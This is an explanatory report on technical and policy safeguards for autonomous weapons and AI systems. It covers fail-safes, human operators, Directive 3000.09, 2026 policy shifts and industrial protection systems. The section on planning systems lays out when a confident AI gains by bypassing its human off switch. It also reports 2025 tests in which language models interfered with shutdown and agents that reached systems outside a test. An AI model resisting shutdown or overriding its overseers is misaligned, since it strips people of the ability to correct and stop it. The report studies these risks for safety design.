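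The operator can no longer change their mind about the attack, because they have neither a picture from the drone nor a working abort command. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes about 33 seconds to cover its last kilometre. In that time, someone walking at 5 kilometres per hour can cover 46 metres, easily enough to reach the target from a nearby doorway.

It is less clear how often jamming also removes the human choice of target. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that all the systems then in use kept significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported in June 2026 that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevented direct control. Neither account gives a count, and they may concern different drones.

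If a drone's software follows one vehicle that a person has marked, jamming removes only the chance to abort. Some drones instead carry a library of permitted target types. If such a drone loses its link and then looks for anything in its library, no person has judged the particular vehicle it hits, and every weakness of learned target recognition applies.

A designer could keep some of the protection by setting a time limit. For example, the software might complete an attack only if the link fails within 15 seconds of impact, and otherwise steer the drone away. At 30 metres per second, this would limit unsupervised flight towards a target to 450 metres. An enemy could still defeat the drone by jamming it from further out, so designers would probably extend the limit as jammers improved. Alternatively, the drone could unroll a fibre-optic cable behind it. Radio jamming does not affect the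 cable, so the operator keeps both the picture and the abort command, but the cable can break.

### Weapons that disable themselves

A timer or a battery that runs down inside a munition can disable it without a signal or a position reading. Mines need such mechanisms because they may stay in the ground long after the soldiers who laid them have left. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers mines and booby traps, sets numerical limits on how often these mechanisms may fail.

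The technical annex to *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) limits how long anti-personnel mines can remain active if they are dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery, rockets or similar weapons. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

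For every 1,000 activated mines, the rule allows up to 100 that have not self-destructed after 30 days and one that is still dangerous after 120 days. If exactly 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in at most 1 per cent of those mines for the rule to be met, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. As with the locks on a nuclear weapon, this calculation assumes that the mechanisms fail independently, but damp that gets into the casing might damage both.

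The backup can be simple. The treaty defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component that the mine needs, such as a battery. If the fuze needs electricity, the mine stops working when the battery goes flat, so the backup needs no timer or explosive charge of its own. The mine still contains explosive, and someone who finds it cannot tell by looking that it is inert. The treaty therefore prohibits fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-tampering device that can outlast it.

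The numerical limits also apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas. The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is weaker. It requires self-destruction or neutralisation and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no maximum failure rate. The treaty does not cover anti-ship mines. States could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The treaty relies on national reports and consultations, without inspections, so its figures are design requirements rather than measurements of how mines have performed.

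An attack drone would need to disable itself within minutes instead of days. A charge that destroyed its electronics after a crash would hinder workshops like those that rebuild captured Vampires. But the charge could kill the drone's crew if it went off during loading, or people below if it went off over a street. Disabling only the fuze is safer for those nearby, but it leaves the enemy with the motors and the explosive.

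### Systems that plan

Software that plans by comparing the expected results of different actions may include its off switch in its calculations, unlike a mine or a jammed drone, which has no representation of the switch. Colijn and Podar call the resulting danger the "stop button problem" and imagine a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" that disregards a recall because it conflicts with that order. They offer no test results, but the reasoning behind the example is older than current AI.

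A machine can resist shutdown without an instinct for survival. If its goal is to fetch coffee, a plan that keeps it running scores better because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. The same applies to almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and critics replied that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to preserve itself.

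To test the argument formally, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot and a human with an off switch. The robot is designed to benefit the human but is uncertain what the human wants. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

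Suppose the robot is software that runs part of a power grid, and the action is to disconnect a district. With probability 0.6 this prevents a larger blackout and is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it cuts off a hospital for no good reason and is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working.

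Now suppose the software is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, and the human chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. The software does better by bypassing the human, so it no longer has an incentive to accept correction.

| Probability that the action is good | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
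|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 |

In this example, neither the system's confidence nor human error is enough on its own to remove the incentive to defer. If the system is 95 per cent confident, deferring is still better as long as the human is wrong less than about 9.5 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the incentive as the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative. If *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) the probability that the human allows it, the incentive is

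Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value. With a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision then works like free information about the sign of *U*.

If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

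Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on the action's value. If the switch went off at random, π′ would be zero and deferring would never be the best choice.

In this model, a machine can be right to resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the machine's own estimate of its reliability, which may be too high. Classifiers can be over 90 per cent confident about aircraft of a type they have never seen. If the grid software is 95 per cent confident but the true probability is 60 per cent, it will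 act. The true expected value of acting is −2, while deferring even to the error-prone human would have been worth 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving the machine an accurate measure of its uncertainty about what people want, which is difficult with current learned models. Making the machine as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because a machine with no information about what people want has no useful action to propose. The loss of value grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

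The game also covers only a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only further source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The extension still assumes that the robot aims to benefit the human, which training a model does not guarantee.

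### Interruptions during learning

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in 2016. People may need to interrupt a machine repeatedly while it is still learning, and the interruptions can distort what it learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the problem as how to design agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Orseau and Armstrong called this property safe interruptibility.

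Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. On 40 per cent of its trips along the short route, an operator makes it turn back at a crossing, and it earns nothing. A learning method called Sarsa values the crossing by what the robot actually does next, including moves the operator forced. It therefore values the short route at 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the robot learns to take the long route and avoid the operator. Q-learning, another standard method, values the crossing by the best move available there. It still values the short route at 10 points, so the interruptions do not change the robot's preference.

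*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the formal condition for safe interruptibility, which is that the machine still eventually learns behaviour that would be optimal without interruptions. The interruptions may become more frequent over time, but they must leave the machine enough freedom to explore. Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, while Sarsa needs a modification.

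Safe interruptibility makes the learner ignore the reason for an interruption, whereas the robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision as evidence. Which is better depends on why the operator intervened. A robot stopped because a forklift happened to be passing should not conclude that its route is bad, but one stopped because it was about to hit someone should learn from the interruption. The guarantee of safe interruptibility also concerns learning, so it offers little reassurance about a trained model that takes its off switch into account when planning.

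### Tests on current models

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published tests in which some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. In July 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI reached computer systems outside the test.

Researchers disagree about what the shutdown tests show. Some consider them early evidence for Omohundro's argument, since the models interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought conflicting instructions were a better explanation. The models had been told both to complete their tasks and to allow the shutdown, and in DeepMind's version of the test they complied once they were clearly told that the shutdown took priority. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not stop it in every model.

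The explanation matters to a designer, because better instructions would fix ambiguity but not conflicting goals. It matters less to an operator whose grid software has just ignored a stop command. Whichever explanation is right, the operator should be able to stop the system without the model's cooperation. A rocket's termination system has a power supply and logic separate from those of the guidance computer, and a switch that cuts power to a drone's motors or a server can be separate in the same way. The July incident was a failure of containment, not evidence that the agents resisted shutdown. But it shows a limit of a separate switch, because cutting power to one computer does not undo what an agent has already done on another.

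## Human operators as the last safeguard, and what governments require

Even when a switch works independently of the machine, someone has to press it in time. With most weapons that person is an operator at a console, who has to catch whatever the other safeguards have missed. The operator must notice a problem, understand it, decide to intervene and act before the weapon does harm.

The overall result can be poor even if no single step looks bad. Suppose an operator notices 95 per cent of wrong attacks, understands 80 per cent of those, decides to stop 90 per cent of the ones understood, and acts in time on 80 per cent of those. The operator then prevents 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 55 per cent, of the wrong attacks. In the Red Sea incident of 2024, an officer noticed the friendly marking, but the order to hold fire was slow to come.

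*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes weapons by how a person can intervene. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the operator halts it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. The damage from a fault depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the machine runs before someone corrects it.

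If a battery launches a missile at a false target every ten seconds, and its operator takes 45 seconds to notice, understand and halt it, it will already have launched five missiles. A battery that waited for approval would have launched none unless the operator approved the mistake. Scharre therefore describes the person in the loop as a natural fail-safe. Without that person, he warns, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type could do the same at the same time.

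His argument works best if the operator has information the machine lacks. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews had little information beyond the machine's labels.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies the objects on its radar by speed, height and path, and displays a symbol for each. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, because an incoming ballistic missile may leave only seconds to respond.

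Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado GR4A was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it near the border and killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen seemed to be heading for the battery, and the crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

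The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one set of codes that might have identified the jet. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change.

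Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged it, though nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so two missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the crew had moved from approving shots to supervising them without realising it.

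The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. If the computer had misidentified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a threat, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. The batteries also engaged two friendly jets, so nearly one in five of their engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

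The Board criticised the poor performance of friend-or-foe equipment, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic operating method in which crews were trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Later software let Patriot distinguish more types of target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, also called for a review of the operators' role and much more demanding training, because the operator of a mostly automatic system must be able to recognise implausible outputs.

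That recommendation is harder to carry out than a software update. The Patriot crew who approved the shot at the Tornado relied on the same radar track and label as the computer, so their approval was not an independent check. More time or a working radio link to other units might have given them a reason to disagree.

### Experiments on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately. It can make people miss a danger the machine has not reported, or act on a report that other evidence contradicts.

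Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate, and half of them also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, 59 per cent of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97 per cent of those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

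A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

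The participants were not soldiers, and the task was deliberately difficult, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves. But they had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. Some designers propose this sequence to protect against automation bias, but it was not enough to prevent it in this study.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn used a larger sample, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Describing the AI as highly tested also affected how people used it.

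If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance. Trained operators may do better than the public because they have seen their equipment fail, but their training can also teach the wrong lesson, as it did for the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. None of these experiments reproduced that crew's situation, in which they had a minute to decide and their own lives seemed to be at risk.

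### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the machine

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when choosing the weapon, the area and the type of target.

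Several requirements concern the machine itself and correspond to safeguards that engineers can build:

| Requirement | Corresponding safeguard | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Prevention and damage limits | The maximum acceptable failure rate |
| Complete attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intended | Clocks and boundaries checked on board | How long the time and how large the area may be |
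| If that is impossible, end the attack or get further input from the operator | A supervisory controller with a stop as its fallback | How the weapon should end an attack |
| Resist tampering and interference by unauthorised people | Locks, signatures and secure communications | The level of protection for each weapon |
| Show operators the system's status and how to switch functions on and off | A usable control panel | How much time operators need |

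The third requirement is the hardest for a jammed drone to meet. If the drone can no longer keep to the intended time and area and has no link to its operator, it would have to end the attack to comply. It could comply while continuing towards a vehicle its operator has just marked, but not while searching a city for any target after losing track of its position, unless its commander had intended that.

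The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and further tests when the design changes after the initial operational trials. The Pentagon's research chief must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive sets no thresholds itself, whereas the nuclear standard limits the chance of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

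Certain autonomous weapons must pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before they enter service, and each requires approval from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. If a change to the algorithm, targets or operating environment takes a weapon outside what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

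Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need this senior review. Nor do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if their targets are objects rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding a base would generally fit this description. Exempt weapons must still meet the other requirements, but three officials would not normally review the type of weapon involved in the best-documented accidents.

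Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) stressed that the revised directive forbids no category of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. An official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. The lack of known cases is little evidence of how strict the reviews are, because nobody may have built a weapon that needed one, or the reviews may have been secret.

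### American policy in 2026

In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to adopt AI much faster. The memorandum called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and for a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. It did not repeal the 2023 directive's human-judgement requirement. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, still described the directive as current in June. But the directive is department policy rather than law, so the department can change or waive it without Congress.

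The contract terms led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use it for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. According to Broadband Breakfast, President Trump then tried to end the federal government's use of Claude. Anthropic sued after Hegseth moved to have it classed as a supply-chain risk, a category intended for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might sabotage national security systems.

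The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that the government, not a supplier, should decide lawful use. These claims are compatible, because a government can have the right to set the limit and still set it too loosely. A contract is also not well suited to setting safety rules, because it binds only one supplier and its rivals may accept other terms.

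The next change was a joint targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April without publishing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Scharre's terms, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

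The same document warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not strictly conflict, but the doctrine shows how planners expect practice to change.

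On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished revision is possible, as the targeting doctrine shows.

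Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a lawyers' summary, reports that the memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Contracts must ensure that no company can disable the AI or prevent its use. This contract rule removes a possible safeguard, such as a supplier's power to withdraw cloud-only access, but it also protects soldiers from a supplier switching off a system during a battle. The armed forces would control the remaining stop mechanisms.

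In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would make some safeguards for autonomous weapons compulsory. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate. They would also need failsafe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

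Some of these demands are easier to meet than others. Manual control is a good fallback for a vehicle with a working link, but it is useless when a drone is jammed, so the drone also needs a safe action it can take alone. A weapon can store the image and scores that led to an attack, but a learned model has no written logic to record. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could show how often operators catch mistakes. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for the draft's tests, but that year's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office.

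The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and recommends a new command for autonomous systems. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its version.

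The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on a joint text by mid-November. The Pentagon meanwhile went ahead with planning the new command, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described a December memo with a target of establishing it by October 2027. The Senate's technical requirements were therefore still only proposals in early December 2026.

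### The British review

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reported that the government said it had no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. The term "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase "appropriate levels".

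The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules in February 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify removing the human from the decision. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June that officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

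No decision to lift it had been made public by December. In a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the defence minister Luke Pollard still promised human involvement and legal, safety and control safeguards. The review may yet define what kind of involvement counts. For example, a commander who sets a target type and a boundary in the morning is involved in an attack that afternoon without having seen what the weapon is about to hit.

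### Whether to loosen the rules

The first argument for looser rules is speed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited a space interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. He also wanted underwater systems that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz on their own. Requiring a person to approve each step would make the interceptor too slow, and few civilians would be near the missile or the mines.

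Their second argument is that an army that insists on a live link loses many drones to jamming. The third is scale. The Pentagon asked for about $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before. Senator Joni Ernst told Michael that the directive was not designed for that pace. Three senior officials could not examine every variant closely if software changed each week.

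However, the directive already allows most of what people making these arguments want. It exempts many fast defensive weapons from senior review and lets a weapon finish an attack without a link if it stays within the intended limits. The space interceptor might need approval, but the directive does not forbid it. Delay is a good reason to hire more reviewers or approve a range of software changes in advance, but a much weaker reason to drop the limits on time and area. Those limits cost little money and do not depend on how well a model recognises targets.

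Opponents of looser rules point to mistakes that people missed even under current rules. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which had killed an estimated 120 children. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) relays allegations that a US strike on a school, apparently the same one, relied on outdated data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight missed the error. If that is correct, both sides can cite the case, because the human check failed to prevent the deaths but was also the only chance to catch the mistake.

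The same article reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Military leaders, including Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, have urged caution. Semafor quoted Bradley's concern that AI should deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

The choice is partly about which errors to accept. On a ship under missile attack, hundreds of people could die if the crew has to wait a minute for approval. A drone hunting vehicles in a town puts more bystanders at risk and can often wait. A single rule for both would be either too slow for the ship or too permissive for the town.

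### International demands for technical safeguards

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, takes much of its technical content from American policy. States that endorse it agree to test systems within well-defined uses throughout their service lives. They should be able to detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and to disengage or deactivate it. This wording is close to that of one of the AI principles in Directive 3000.09. They should also train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require inspections or set maximum failure rates.

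Talks on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already sets failure limits for some mines. A group of government experts agreed in 2023 that states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation when necessary to comply with the law. Later drafts also mentioned self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanisms. These measures resemble the mine rules but lack figures that engineers could test against.

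Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reported that the group had reached consensus on the elements of an instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it would be binding. The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

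The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Enforcing a ban on unpredictable weapons would require a test of predictability. Developers could measure how often a weapon misidentifies targets in known conditions, but they would still have to agree on which unfamiliar conditions to test.

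### Human control of nuclear use

Governments' strongest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reported that Britain has committed itself to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the Political Declaration contained a similar commitment, but the version states later endorsed did not.

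Outsiders cannot easily check these statements of policy. An inspector could watch two officers turn their keys without learning what software had shaped the warning on their screens. The Senate committee's draft would put part of the American policy into law by prohibiting AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee's draft would not do.

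A person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for everything they know about the situation. A president who receives a false warning of a missile attack might have only minutes to respond. If an AI system had combined the sensor data and reported high confidence, the president would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A separate radar or satellite, with its own software and analysts, could give the president a reason to wait.

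## Protection systems in power plants, industry and markets

The owners of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors already pay for separate instruments of this kind. One set of computers runs the plant, keeping pressures and temperatures near their targets. A second system, called a protection system or safety-instrumented system, has its own sensors and logic. It acts only when a reading becomes dangerous, so it may sit idle for years. It resembles a Simplex monitor whose fallback is to shut the plant down.

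### How a protection system works

Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides a protection system into sensors, a logic solver and actuating items such as valves or brakes. Suppose gas flows into a vessel that can withstand 40 bar, and the plant's control computer holds the pressure at 25 bar by adjusting a feed valve. If that valve sticks open, the pressure climbs. At 32 bar, the protection system's own sensors signal the logic solver, which cuts the power to a second valve on the same pipe, and a spring closes it. A power failure or a broken wire would also close the second valve.

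The logic is a single comparison, so engineers can test it by feeding the system a false reading of 33 bar and watching the valve. The protection system works the same way whatever is making the pressure rise. It has separate sensors and a separate valve because the control computer's equipment may have failed.

Plants usually have further layers of protection, such as alarms with instructions for operators, relief valves, fire walls and evacuation procedures. Rausand counts a layer as independent only if engineers can demonstrate that no common-cause failure could disable both it and another layer.

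Engineers use the term "demand" for any situation that requires the protection system to act. A shutdown without a demand halts production, and restarting a large plant has its own hazards.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a range of failure probabilities. The last column of the table, from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, gives the factor by which a safety function at each level reduces the frequency of accidents.

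| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |

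The chance of failing on a demand applies to functions that the plant needs no more than about once a year, and the hourly figure applies to those in frequent or constant use. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1, while an airliner's electronic flight controls would need SIL 4.

Engineers choose a level by comparing how often the danger would arise with how often they can tolerate the accident. Suppose pressure in the vessel would rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will accept a rupture no more than once in 50,000 years. The safeguards together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. If an independent relief valve fails once in 100 demands, it provides a factor of 100. The protection system then has to provide the remaining factor of 50, which requires SIL 1. Without the relief valve, the system would need SIL 3.

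The probability of failure depends heavily on how often staff test the equipment, because a valve that nobody has moved for years may have seized without anyone noticing. If a part fails unnoticed at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of length τ, the average chance that it has failed when a demand comes is roughly λτ/2. For a valve that seizes once in 50 years on average and that staff test yearly, the chance is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. Monthly tests would reduce it to less than 0.001.

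### Voting between sensors

Designers can improve on a single sensor by installing several and setting a rule for how many must agree. Each sensor with its wiring is called a channel. Suppose each channel misses a demand with probability 0.01 and has a 0.01 chance of giving a false signal in a given month.

| Arrangement | Shuts down when | Chance of missing a demand | Chance of a false shutdown in a month |
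|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The channel signals | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | Either channel signals | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | Both channels signal | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | Any two channels signal | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A one-out-of-two arrangement misses a demand only if both channels do, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A two-out-of-three arrangement misses a demand if at least two of its channels do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, which is three times as high as for one-out-of-two but still very low.

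The difference in false shutdowns is much larger. The one-out-of-two plant would have one about every four years, and the two-out-of-three plant one about every 280 years. Staff can also take one of the three sensors out for repair and still have two working. These figures assume that the channels fail independently, which would not be true if a technician had miscalibrated all three.

Voting improves the reliability of only the components it is applied to. If the sensors fail on 0.0003 of demands, the logic solver on 0.0001 and a single shut-off valve on 0.01, the whole function fails on about 0.0104 of demands and reaches only SIL 1. Adding a second valve to the same pipe, so that either valve can stop the gas, would reduce the total to about 0.0005, which is within SIL 3.

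### When the safety system is the target

In 2017 intruders attacked the protection system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the plant's office network through its control network to the safety controllers. There they installed the Triton malware, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. They could have prevented a shutdown during a real emergency.

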